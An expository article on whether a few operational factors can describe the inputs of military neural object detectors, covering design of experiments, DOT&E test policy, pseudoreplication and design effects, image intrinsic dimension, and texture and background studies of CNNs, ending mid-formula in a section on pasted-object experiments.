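# Can a Few Operational Factors Describe the Inputs of Neural Perception Systems?

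## How operational tests use factors, and what is in dispute

An operational test is a trial of a military system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Trained soldiers, sailors or pilots do their jobs with the system, and the testers judge whether it helps them accomplish the mission. In developmental testing, which usually comes earlier and has a narrower purpose, engineers check the design against its technical specification. The US Air Force has long divided testing this way, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of how that service should test AI.

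No test can cover every circumstance of war, so testers choose a short list of conditions, called factors, such as terrain, weather, range, target type and time of day. Each value testers set for a factor is a level, such as "night" for time of day. A combination of levels, such as night, long range and woodland, is a cell. Testers run the system in several cells and infer from the results how it will perform in use.

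Some newer systems contain a neural network that detects vehicles, people or ships in camera images, radar returns or lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). The network learns to recognize these objects from labelled examples, not from rules that engineers wrote down. This raises doubt about the short list of factors, because the conditions that matter to a radar engineer or a tank commander may not be the ones that determine when the network fails.

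### A design with eight cells

Design of experiments is the statistical method of choosing which cells to test, and how often, to estimate the factors' effects. For example, testers of a drone-mounted system that looks for vehicles might vary three factors with two levels each: short or long range, day or night, and open ground or woodland. This gives eight cells. The numbers below are invented and tidier than real ones would be.

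| Range | Time | Terrain | Share of vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Day | Open | 96% |
| Long | Day | Open | 86% |
| Short | Night | Open | 92% |
| Long | Night | Open | 62% |
| Short | Day | Woodland | 90% |
| Long | Day | Woodland | 80% |
| Short | Night | Woodland | 86% |
| Long | Night | Woodland | 56% |

The main effect of a factor is the average result at one level minus the average at the other. The four long-range cells average 71% and the four short-range cells 91%, so the main effect of range is a loss of 20 points. Likewise, night lowers the average by 14 points and woodland by 6. The design needs relatively few trials because every cell is used in all three comparisons.

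An interaction exists when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Long range lowers performance by 10 points during the day and 30 at night, so the 20-point average is wrong for both. Terrain does not interact with range or time of day here, since woodland lowers performance by 6 points regardless of either.

All of this fits into one equation. Let R be −1 for short range and +1 for long, T be −1 for day and +1 for night, and W be −1 for open ground and +1 for woodland. Then:

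share found = 0.81 − 0.10R − 0.07T − 0.03W − 0.05RT

Each coefficient is half the corresponding effect, because moving from −1 to +1 is a change of two units. Statisticians call this kind of fitted equation a response surface. Eight cells can support up to eight terms (the overall average, three main effects, three two-factor interactions and one three-factor interaction), but five are enough in this example.

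The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the tests of major weapons. Its *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) includes a staff training course that works through a missile test with the same pattern. The test has sixteen shots that vary range, altitude, airspeed and missile variant. The average miss distance, in unstated units, works out at about 11 for short range and low speed, 9 for short range and high speed, 10 for long range and low speed, and 41 for long range and high speed. The average miss was large only when both range and speed were high. A pilot who knew only the main effect of airspeed would avoid fast launches at short range, where speed did no harm. Yet the four shots at short range and low speed missed by 1.1 to 26.6, although neither altitude nor missile variant had a statistically detectable effect.

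The order of the trials also matters. If a crew fires all its short-range shots first, it learns the system along the way, and its long-range shots then look better than they should. A random order spreads the crew's learning, the afternoon haze and any unanticipated influences across all the cells, so that none of them is mistaken for the effect of a factor. Randomization does not remove the variation these influences cause, and testers need replication, meaning repeated trials in the same cell, to measure it.

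Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the drone test has 20 vehicles in each cell, 160 in all, and the analysts accept the usual 5% risk of reporting an effect that does not exist. They would detect the 20-point effect of range about nine times in ten, but the 6-point effect of terrain only about one time in six. To detect the terrain effect nine times in ten, they would need roughly 1,800 vehicles. These figures assume independent trials, and twenty video frames of one parked truck are not twenty independent trials. The correction for this, called the design effect, is part of the statistics of influences left off the list. Because each hit or miss carries so little information, the DOT&E course recommends a continuous measure where one exists, such as the distance at which the system first detects a mine, instead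 of a yes or no.

### Why the Pentagon adopted it

Before 2010 the Pentagon had no standard method for testing military systems, according to *Implementing Design and Analysis of Experiments in the US Department of Defense*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses. That began to change in February 2009, when technical staff from the services' test agencies met with DOT&E and two experts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The group recommended serious consideration of design of experiments for every test program, but did not promise that it would make tests cheaper. The agencies' commanders endorsed the group's findings in DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2009).

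In October 2010 J. Michael Gilmore, then DOT&E's director, moved the endorsement closer to a rule. DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE)* (2010) lists what he wanted to see before approving a test plan: a goal, quantitative measures of mission success, the factors that affect those measures, broad coverage of the factors' levels, and figures for power and confidence.

Gilmore gave his reasons most clearly in a complaint he sent to the Navy's test force three years later, DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013). He objected that too many Navy plans compared one overall average with one required number. He pointed out that if a system is perfect in one set of conditions and useless in another, its average of 50% is meaningless. He also objected to confounding, in which two factors change together. Testers of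 a guided rocket had made every low-altitude run at short slant range and every high-altitude run at long slant range, so nobody could tell whether altitude or range had changed the results.

The training course describes a subtler case, in which sonar on a Virginia-class submarine seemed to detect mines less well in a follow-on test than in the original one. When analysts separated the results by mine type, they found no significant change in the sonar's performance, but the second minefield held a different mix of mines. Comparing a neural network's scores on two collections of images can mislead in the same way, because a change in the mix of cases can look like a change in performance.

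### Why it worked for radars, guns and crews

An operational test samples a few combinations of factor levels, and a fitted equation estimates performance between them. This method assumes that a few main effects and low-order interactions dominate most systems, which Gilmore called the principle of sparsity of effects in DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013). He therefore considered a second-order equation, with main effects, two-factor interactions and squared terms, generally adequate for describing the large changes in performance.

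For radar, physics gives good reason to make this assumption. The strength of the echo from a target falls with the fourth power of range, so at twice the distance the radar receives a sixteenth of the signal, and the probability of detection declines smoothly. Trials at 10 and 20 kilometres are therefore a good guide to performance at 15. A gun's shots also scatter gradually more widely as distance and wind increase. Human crews are more variable, but darkness, fatigue and distance degrade their performance gradually too, and a gunner who can recognize a tank beside a hedge can recognize it beside a wall. The Johnson criteria, an old rule that links an observer's chance of recognizing a target to the detail visible across it, depend on this regularity.

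Operational factors can predict average results but not the result of a single shot. The influences left off the list are mostly numerous and small, so they behave like noise around the curve. Where that holds, analysts can pool results from all cells in one equation. In an example from the DOT&E course, pooling narrowed the margins of error by 25 to 50 percent, though such a gain is real only if the equation is right. Gilmore also warned that design of experiments offers no "magical" way to predict performance in regions that nobody has tested.

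### What a neural detector takes in and puts out

A detector is a model that reports which objects are in an image or lidar scan and where they are. Its input is an array of numbers. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, about 6.2 million in all, and a lidar scan is a list of points in space, usually with the strength of each reflection. The detector's neural network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. During training, an algorithm adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, until the network's output comes close to the boxes that people have drawn around objects in example images. The output is a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "truck", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence is a score for ranking the boxes and need not equal the probability that a box is correct.

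To grade the detector, testers match its boxes with the true ones. A common rule accepts a match if the area two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover. A real object without a match is a false negative, or miss, and a reported box without a match is a false alarm. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

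Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a box. For example, in images with 100 trucks, a detector might report 90 boxes at a threshold of 0.5, of which 80 match a truck, so recall is 80% and precision is 89%. At 0.8 it reports 60 boxes, of which 58 match, so recall falls to 58% and precision rises to 97%. At 0.2 it finds 90 trucks but adds 50 false alarms. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number. Analysts plot precision against recall as they lower the threshold, then take the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Researchers like AP because they don't have to choose a threshold. But a fielded system has to run at one, and two detectors with equal AP can perform quite differently at that threshold.

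Two features of detectors fit poorly with the design of experiments. First, false alarms come from sheds, rocks and shadows, which have no target type and which no test plan places on the ground, so a list of factors describing targets explains little about them. Second, a trained network is normally deterministic and gives the same boxes for the same image every time, apart from small numerical differences. A gun crew's repeated shots scatter because the world changes slightly between them, whereas a detector's results scatter among images from one cell entirely because the images differ in ways the factors do not record. This within-cell variation therefore depends on which factors are listed, and it may or may not be small.

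### What the 2024 rules ask of AI

In December 2024 the Department of Defense issued new test policies. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires testers to evaluate a production-representative system, with trained operators, across the full spectrum of natural and man-made environments, including extremes. It lists design of experiments as one example of a suitable scientific method. *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), on test master plans, calls for science-based test design and refers readers to another manual for AI. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, says the new documents reiterate the 2009 standard. That is a generous reading, since Gilmore looked for the elements of design of experiments in every plan, while the new instruction gives the method only as an example.

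The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) concentrates on supervised learning, the kind of training from labelled examples that produces detectors, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. It acknowledges that AI models commonly have strong but "difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on systems and operating conditions. Its main remedy is to require testers to keep an independent test dataset that shares no item with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The dataset must represent operations and include both kinds of example that were in the training data and kinds that were not. Testers must also set criteria for an adequate test, such as how similar the test data are to the training data, or whether the dataset includes the combinations of features that occur in operations.

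The manual's example methods include combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of input settings to find those that cause faults. In 2013 Gilmore had judged such designs inappropriate in most cases for describing performance across conditions, because of their low power, and better suited to software with deterministic outcomes. A neural detector is software with deterministic outcomes, so combinatorial testing suits it by Gilmore's criterion, but the objection about low power also applies because users want to know the detector's average performance.

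The three documents are probably still in force in October 2026. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 and lists no change to the instruction since its first issue. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reported in March 2026 that the department planned to revise its weapon-test policies by the end of the year.

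Enforcement has since weakened. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that in May 2025 the defense secretary ordered DOT&E's authorized civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. Staffing had risen to 45 by that September. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some tests were complete and some programs had ended. GAO concluded that the staff cuts limit both the depth and the breadth of oversight. A January 2026 strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

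### Three meanings of "parameterize"

Under Gilmore's 2010 guidance, operators and engineers draw up the factor list at the start of planning, using what they know about what makes a job hard for people and for conventional sensors. Whether that knowledge covers a neural network is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what it means to say that a few factors "parameterize" the network's inputs. For example, suppose that the system that found 56% of the vehicles in the invented cell of long range, night and woodland is a neural detector.

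The statement may mean that factors predict the average in a stated condition. For example, if testers draw a new batch of images from the same woods, at the same range, on similar nights, the detector again finds about 56%. This claim is the easiest to satisfy, because any large collection of images has an average, and a random sample will recover it even if the factors have nothing to do with how the network works. The claim is informative only when it extends to untested cells, because then the averages must change from cell to cell as the equation assumes.

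It may mean, more ambitiously, that factors predict which images fail. The detector misses 44 of every 100 trucks in the cell, and the equation assigns each truck the same 56% chance of detection. If something off the list separates the trucks the detector finds from those it misses (a tarpaulin, say, or the texture of the ground behind), the equation gives the right detection rate for the cell but cannot predict which trucks will be missed. The rate is enough for an officer planning a month of surveillance flights, but an operator looking at an empty screen cannot tell from it whether the detector works in the wood in front of him.

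It may also mean that results carry over to new places and times. The "woodland" in the test was one wood, at one range, in one season, but a birch forest on another continent in March has the same label in the test plan. The National Academies regard it as certain that deployed models will meet conditions that their training data did not represent. Gilmore's warning about untested regions applies here too, but it is harder to heed. A tester who extrapolates from 20 kilometres to 40 can see the gap in the numbers, but a tester who extrapolates from one woodland to another cannot, because the test design records both as the same level.

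## What statistics says about influences left off the factor list

A neural detector always gives the same boxes for the same image, so chance affects its test results only through which images the testers happened to collect. Two images from the same cell may differ in the angle of a turret, a patch of snow, or random noise in the camera's sensor.

Long before neural networks, statisticians worked out what a tester can conclude when the factor list leaves out some influences. Their results support short factor lists, but only under a condition that a single test range cannot meet.

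### How much of the variation a factor covers

Score each truck 1 if the detector misses it and 0 if it finds it. If the share of misses is p, the variance of these scores (their average squared distance from the overall average) is p(1 − p). It divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between cell averages + average variance within cells

Suppose a detector misses 5% of trucks by day and 35% at night, and the two cells are equally common. The overall miss rate is 20%, so the total variance is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Each cell's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.15, so the variance between cells is 0.15² = 0.0225. The variance within cells is 0.0475 by day and 0.2275 at night, which averages 0.1375, and 0.0225 + 0.1375 = 0.16. Time of day therefore explains 0.0225 of 0.16, or 14%.

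The factor can multiply the miss rate by seven and still score this low because it does not identify which trucks the detector will miss. Even at night the detector finds most trucks, so the best guess for any single truck is that the detector will find it. Knowing the hour does not change that guess, which is wrong 20% of the time overall. The factor is still very useful for planning because seven of every eight misses happen at night, so a commander who wants fewer misses should fly by day.

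The equation for the invented eight-cell drone test reproduces all eight cell averages exactly, but it is nearly useless for predicting which images fail. This is because the variance between cells is only 0.0183 out of a total of 0.1539, or 12%.

Because a gun's shots scatter, the variance within a cell has a minimum that a longer list of factors cannot lower. A deterministic detector has no such minimum, since a detailed enough list would give every cell a miss rate of either 0 or 100%. But that list might need an entry for every pixel in the image, and a tester cannot work out from mathematics alone how quickly the variance within cells shrinks as the list grows.

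Testers can measure the effect of influences left off the factor list. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) recommended that every major test plan compare the variation within test scenarios with the variation between them, and suggested small pilot tests to estimate both. It listed differences between users, changes in the weather and differences between prototypes as causes of variation within a scenario. It did not list the look of the ground behind the target, which matters little to a missile's fuze.

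### Why a random sample forgives an incomplete list

If testers draw their night images at random from all the night images the detector will process in use, tarpaulins, snow and odd shadows turn up in the sample about as often as they do in use. The share of missed trucks is then an unbiased estimate, meaning it doesn't tend to come out too high or too low. This holds even if the testers don't know that tarpaulins matter or how the detector works. With 100 images and a true detection rate of 80%, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or 4 percentage points, however many influences the list omits.

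This is the best defence of classical design, and it is valid within its limits. It also lets testers combine results from different cells. If a quarter of missions take place at night, the detector in the two-cell example will miss 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 35% = 12.5% of trucks overall. The National Research Council describes similar averages that weight each scenario by its frequency and military importance.

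Testers need not allocate missions according to the weights. The Army planned its test of the Stryker armoured vehicle by allocating missions in proportion to their expected frequency in the field. The National Academies report *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation* argues that this was unnecessary, because analysts can reweight the results afterwards, which lets testers run more missions where they expect to learn most. But analysts can only reweight recorded conditions. If half the trucks in a test carry tarpaulins and only a tenth of the enemy's do, the average will be wrong, and analysts cannot correct it unless testers recorded which trucks had tarpaulins.

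### One wood is one observation

The defence assumes a random sample of the images encountered in use. A test range has one wooded area, one stretch of open ground and a few vehicles. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* gives an example for a precision-guided weapon in which terrain has four levels for attacks on stationary land targets. Four is a reasonable number of terrain types, but the test may include only one place of each type.

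*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) gives the example of an experiment to test whether maple leaves rot faster one metre down in a lake or ten metres down, with eight bags of leaves sunk at each depth. If all eight bags at a depth lie at the same spot, a significant difference shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed as much. Hurlbert regarded the bags as measuring instruments and the spots as the things they measure. He coined the word pseudoreplication for analyses that count the instruments as independent cases, and he found it in 48% of the ecological experiments he reviewed that used statistical tests.

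By the same reasoning, 20 drone passes over one wood measure one wood 20 times. The passes resemble one another because they share a background, and the intraclass correlation expresses how much:

correlation = variance between woods / (variance between woods + variance within woods)

At 0, the result of one pass says nothing about the next pass over the same wood. At 1, all passes over a wood have the same result. If testers make m passes over each wood, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

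design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

For 20 passes with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so they are worth about 3 independent passes. At a detection rate of 80%, the standard error would be 0.09 if the 20 passes were independent. Correcting for the correlation multiplies it by the square root of 6.7, which gives 0.23.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption and was not measured on any detector. It implies that detection rates vary from wood to wood with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. If the correlation were 0.05, the 20 passes would count as about 10 independent passes. The next table keeps the correlation at 0.3 and changes only how the testers distribute their passes.

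| Woods | Passes over each | Total passes | Design effect | Equivalent independent passes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300.7 | 3.3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 0.09 |

Adding 980 passes over the same wood barely reduces the standard error, but moving 15 of the original 20 passes to three other woods cuts it by more than 40%.

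Clustering by itself does not bias an average. According to *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*, a review of medical trials, ignoring the clustering of patients who share a doctor leaves the estimate of a treatment's effect unbiased but can make its standard error too small. Likewise, if testers pick one wood at random from all the woods where the system will operate, their average is unbiased, and their only mistake is to report a standard error of 9 points instead of 23. If they pick the wood because it is on the range, the average may also be biased, and the design effect does not measure that bias.

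### Why the test cannot supply the correction

Testers could correct their standard errors if they knew the correlation, but they cannot estimate it from one wood per cell. Suppose the detector finds 18 of 20 trucks in a cell's only wood. It may find about 90% in every wood, or it may find 60% in most woods and this one is easy. Testers cannot tell which is true, because the correlation depends on differences between woods and the cell has only one.

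Comparisons between terrains fail for the same reason. If "woodland" always means the wood at the north end of the range and "open ground" always means the field at the south end, site and terrain change together, as altitude and slant range did in the rocket test that Gilmore criticized. In the invented drone test, woodland lowered detection by 6 points, which could be an effect of trees in general or of the soil, light and undergrowth in that wood. With 20 passes over each place and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference between one wood and one field is 33 points. Roughly 1,800 vehicles would be enough to detect the 6-point effect reliably if trials were independent, but no number is enough with only one wood and one field. A lack-of-fit test would not reveal the problem either, because the repeated trials it relies on share the same site.

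Randomizing the order of trials does not separate the effects of terrain and site, because a tester can randomly choose the range for each run but not whether a site is wooded. The only way to separate them is to test at several sites of each terrain type.

A trial with such a design compared three intensities of weight training with a control group, each on its own college campus in China. Body fat changed by 0.97 points in the control group and by 1.26, 2.44 and 3.90 points at low, medium and high intensity, which looks like a textbook dose-response curve. In *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, a commentary on the trial, Keller, Deemer and colleagues (2025) objected that the curve could equally reflect differences between the four campuses. With one campus per condition, the data contain no information about how much campuses vary, and Keller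 and colleagues concluded that no statistical method could fix this.

Perrett and Higgins offer a partial solution in *A Method for Analyzing Unreplicated Agricultural Experiments*. They had four greenhouses, each with a different treatment against spider mites and eight potted geraniums of the relevant variety. They could not estimate from the experiment how much greenhouses differ, so they used mite counts from before the treatments began. Across eight varieties of geranium, the estimated correlation between plants in the same greenhouse ranged from 0.00 to 0.30. Even when they assumed the highest value, the differences between treatments were too large to attribute to chance. Testers of a detector could do something similar by running it on recorded images from dozens of woods and assuming a cautiously high correlation between results from the same wood. But this requires data from more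 sites, and it is reliable only to the extent that those sites resemble the ones in the test.

Guessing the correlation is risky even for experienced researchers. Schmidt (2017), in *Randomised and non-randomised studies to estimate the effect of community-level public health*, describes a large trial of two ways to find tuberculosis cases, in which the design effect was much higher than the planners expected. The trial cost 15 million dollars, and its effects were large enough to matter for public health, but the margins of error were too wide to interpret. Schmidt puts the minimum at four to six communities for each side of a comparison. Three are too few because six sites can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if terrain had no effect, there would still be a one in ten chance that the three woods were the three worst or the three best sites. With four woods and four fields,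 the chance is one in 35.

The Army made a similar mistake in its Stryker test plan, which treated 10,140 potential casualties over 36 missions as independent. On that basis, the Army claimed a better than 75% chance of detecting a fall in the casualty rate from 13% to 10%. The National Academies panel pointed out that a battle that starts badly produces many casualties together. With about 280 potential casualties per mission, a correlation of 0.01 between those in the same mission would make the 10,140 equivalent to about 2,700 independent ones. The panel also warned that the Stryker missions and the comparison missions might fall in different seasons, so a difference in foliage or temperature could be mistaken for a difference between vehicles.

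### What survives in a one-site test

A one-site test can measure the effects of range and time of day much better than the effect of terrain. Testers can collect images of the same wood from the air at short and long range, by day and at night, and the effect of the shared background largely cancels out when they compare the results. Agricultural researchers call this blocking, because they apply every treatment within each block of land. The National Academies recommend the same principle for comparing military systems, and say that it improves precision most when the environment has a large effect on performance. Testers of detectors can take it further than testers of tanks, because they can run an old network and a new one on exactly the same images, so that neither gets an easier background.

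The cancellation is complete only if range has the same effect in every wood. If dark soil hides trucks at long range but not at short range, the loss that testers measure over pale soil will be smaller than the loss over dark soil. A one-site test can show that the detector gets worse with distance at that site, but testers need several sites to learn how much the loss varies.

### Images as a sample

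Experimental psychologists had the same argument about words. To find out whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs, a researcher might show 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 50 people. The usual analysis treats the people as a random sample but the words as fixed, as though no other nouns or verbs existed. Its conclusion therefore applies to new people only if they read the same 40 words. If the 20 nouns are unusually short, a researcher who uses different nouns may find no effect.

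Coleman raised this objection in 1964 and Herbert Clark made it famous in 1973, according to *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post on the dispute. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that tests allowing for only one source of variation produced, in extreme cases, at least ten times as many false positives as they should. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) complained in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* that, despite numerous warnings, researchers who showed people photographs of faces still seldom allowed for the fact that other faces might have given different results.

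The objection applies with more force to a detector. A psychologist who treats the words as fixed can still calculate a margin of error from the differences between people. A detector is like a single participant who always gives the same answer to the same image, so if the images are fixed too, nothing varies and the margin of error is zero. Anyone who quotes a margin of error for a detector's recall has therefore assumed that the images are a sample from a larger population. Often nobody says which population. It could be all passes over this wood, all woods in northern Europe, or all the places where the army may fight, and the margin of error is different for each.

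Testers can sometimes treat the background as fixed. If a camera watches one stretch of airfield fence, the background in the test is the same as in use, and only the weather, season and intruders need sampling. But a drone may be used in war anywhere, and testers have no list of future battlefields to sample from. If they sample twenty European woods, they can estimate how much results vary among European woods, but they can't calculate a margin of error for a birch forest on another continent. Statistical theory therefore supports the claim about averages under random sampling, but it does not show that results carry over to places outside the sampled population.

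### What the dimension of an image set proves

A more hopeful argument for short lists is that real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, but choosing them at random almost always produces static. Perhaps a few variables are enough to describe a position within the part that real photographs occupy. The number of variables needed to do this for a set of images is the set's intrinsic dimension. For example, photographs of one truck on a turntable, under constant light, have an intrinsic dimension of one, because the angle determines every pixel.

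*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the intrinsic dimension of sets of images from the pixel-by-pixel distances between them. Doubling the radius around a point takes in twice as many neighbours if the points lie along a line, four times as many if they lie on a surface, and 2 to the power d times as many in d dimensions. The method uses this relationship to infer the dimension from the distances. For each image, it finds the k nearest neighbours, divides the distance to the farthest by the distance to each of the others, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The reciprocal of the average is the estimated dimension. In many dimensions, most of the neighbours lie at nearly the same distance, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large.

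For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimate was between 26 and 43, depending on k. For MS-COCO, a standard collection for training detectors, it was between 22 and 37. The method assumes that the images are independent draws from a smooth surface and are evenly spread within each small neighbourhood, and nobody knows whether photographs meet these conditions. Pope and colleagues therefore checked the method on artificial pictures of dogs, letting only 10 of the image generator's 128 inputs vary, and the estimates settled near 10. This is a good check of the arithmetic, although generated pictures may be smoother than real ones. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018), which estimated the dimension of the feature vectors that networks compute from images, cautions that such estimates depend crucially on how the density of the data varies.

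Even if the estimates are roughly right, they give little support to a list of five factors. Twenty-six variables with two levels each would make about 67 million cells. The dimensions also do not correspond to conditions that a tester could name or set. They are directions along a curved surface, and a change of range or weather might move an image along many of them at once.

A low dimension also does not guarantee that the detector's errors change smoothly. Suppose a fixed camera films a truck driving along a road past a hedge, a shed and a gap. Only the truck's position changes, so the images have one dimension. Yet the detector may find the truck against the hedge, lose it in front of the shed and find it again in the gap, and trials at the two ends of the road would miss the failure in the middle. The dimension also describes only the collection of images it was estimated from. Pictures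 of woods on two continents could have the same dimension and very little in common.

A high dimension would not show that a short list fails. Independent noise in every pixel raises the dimension of an image set to the number of pixels, and Pope and colleagues deliberately raised the dimension of real image sets with a similar method. If the noise is faint, the detector may still return the same boxes. The length of the list needed depends on how many properties of an image affect the detector's errors, which varies with the detector as well as the images. Two detectors with different training may need different lists for the same wood.

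## Experiments that change only texture or background

Field tests make it hard to tell which properties of an image affect a detector's errors, because many of them change together from one site to the next. With image-editing software, researchers can change an object's surface or surroundings, keep nearly everything else the same, and see whether the network's answer changes. These experiments bear mainly on the claim that operational factors predict which images a detector will fail on, because an edit can make the detector miss an object it had found even though range, weather and time of day stay the same.

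### Two early experiments

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. They tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image, on pictures in which shape and texture disagreed. They made these pictures with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image in the surface patterns of another. The best-known example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. From 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, they produced 1,280 such cue-conflict images in 16 everyday categories, including truck, boat and bottle. They used only originals that all four networks had classified correctly, so that unexpected answers could not come from originals the networks failed to recognize.

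People chose the shape in 95.9% of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The share was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

The preference for texture came largely from training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%. They also used their networks as the front end of an object detector. Training on both ordinary and repainted photographs, with a final round on ordinary ones, raised average precision (AP) from 70.7 to 75.1. But the network trained only on repainted photographs, which had the 81% share, scored 70.6. The detection gain therefore seems to have come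 from more varied training and not from the preference for shape itself.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, found that networks could often name the class of an ImageNet photograph from its background alone. They then pasted objects onto two sets of backgrounds, one taken from images of the same class and one chosen at random, and called the difference in accuracy the background gap. Pasting leaves traces that may themselves confuse a network, but both sets contain those traces, so the difference mostly reflects the misleading background.

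Both studies tested classifiers, which name the main object in a picture but do not have to locate it. There is also a dispute about whether the pictures Geirhos and colleagues used measure what they seem to.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. Repainting a boat with the texture of chairs also transfers recognizable pieces of chair and their colour. The repainting covers the whole picture, including the background, so the texture's class occupies far more of the image than the shape's. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

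Burgert and colleagues argue that a cue-conflict image shows which cue a network follows when two disagree, whereas a tester usually wants to know which cue it needs when they agree. They therefore took 800 ordinary pictures in the same 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. To break up an object's outline, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the object's parts, which they call suppressing local shape. To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and to remove colour, they converted the picture to grey. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from an alphabetical list of category names.

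The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each network, or the human group, kept.

| | Outline broken (3 by 3) | Local shape broken (6 by 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
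| CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The two ResNet-50 rows describe the same architecture, but longer training with heavier random alteration of the training images more than doubled the accuracy the model kept when local shape was removed. A tester who knows only which architecture a contractor used therefore cannot tell which changes in a scene will make the model less accurate.

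The comparison between columns is weak because the smoothing filter removed less texture than the shuffle removed shape. On the measures that Burgert and colleagues used to check their method, smoothing left about half of the fine detail, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left under a fifth of the edge structure. The network may have kept 80% of its accuracy under smoothing partly because half the texture remained. The pictures were also easy, since most were the ones on which a ResNet-50 was most confident. Burgert and colleagues repeated the test over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many similar breeds and species. There, the network kept on average 62% of its accuracy with texture smoothed and 24% with local shape broken, which suggests that local shape still matters more but that texture also matters a good deal.

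Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the picture. Burgert and colleagues measured their effect by drawing only the grid lines on unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54% and the full shuffle reduced it to 7%, so the lines explain only part of the loss. With a 4 by 4 grid and modern training, the score was 87% with the lines alone and 84% with the full shuffle. Most of the loss therefore occurred with the lines alone, although the lines also interrupt some real edges.

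The result most relevant to military use comes from Burgert and colleagues, who trained ResNet-50s on five collections of high-resolution aerial and satellite images. These networks depended less on local shape than those trained on everyday photographs and lost substantially more accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture. Removing colour also lowered their accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the losses from smoothing and greying, in some cases by up to 20%. But the task was to name the kind of land in the picture, and farmland or a residential area looks much like a texture. A network that looks for trucks in the same images can use their outlines, so it may depend less on texture.

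### Objects pasted onto new backgrounds

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) ran the background experiment on object detectors. They took 1,079 photographs from COCO, each containing a single labelled object such as a bus, a cow or a chair. They cut out each object and pasted it onto 30 natural backgrounds from Places365, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene, using only backgrounds in which a detector had found no objects. They then ran five detectors with quite different designs on the 32,370 composites.

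To order the backgrounds, Zlotnikov and colleagues needed a number for how well an object fits a scene. They used a measure of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance:

compatibility = log₂ [ P(o,s) / (P(o) × P(s)) ] / −log₂ P(o,s)

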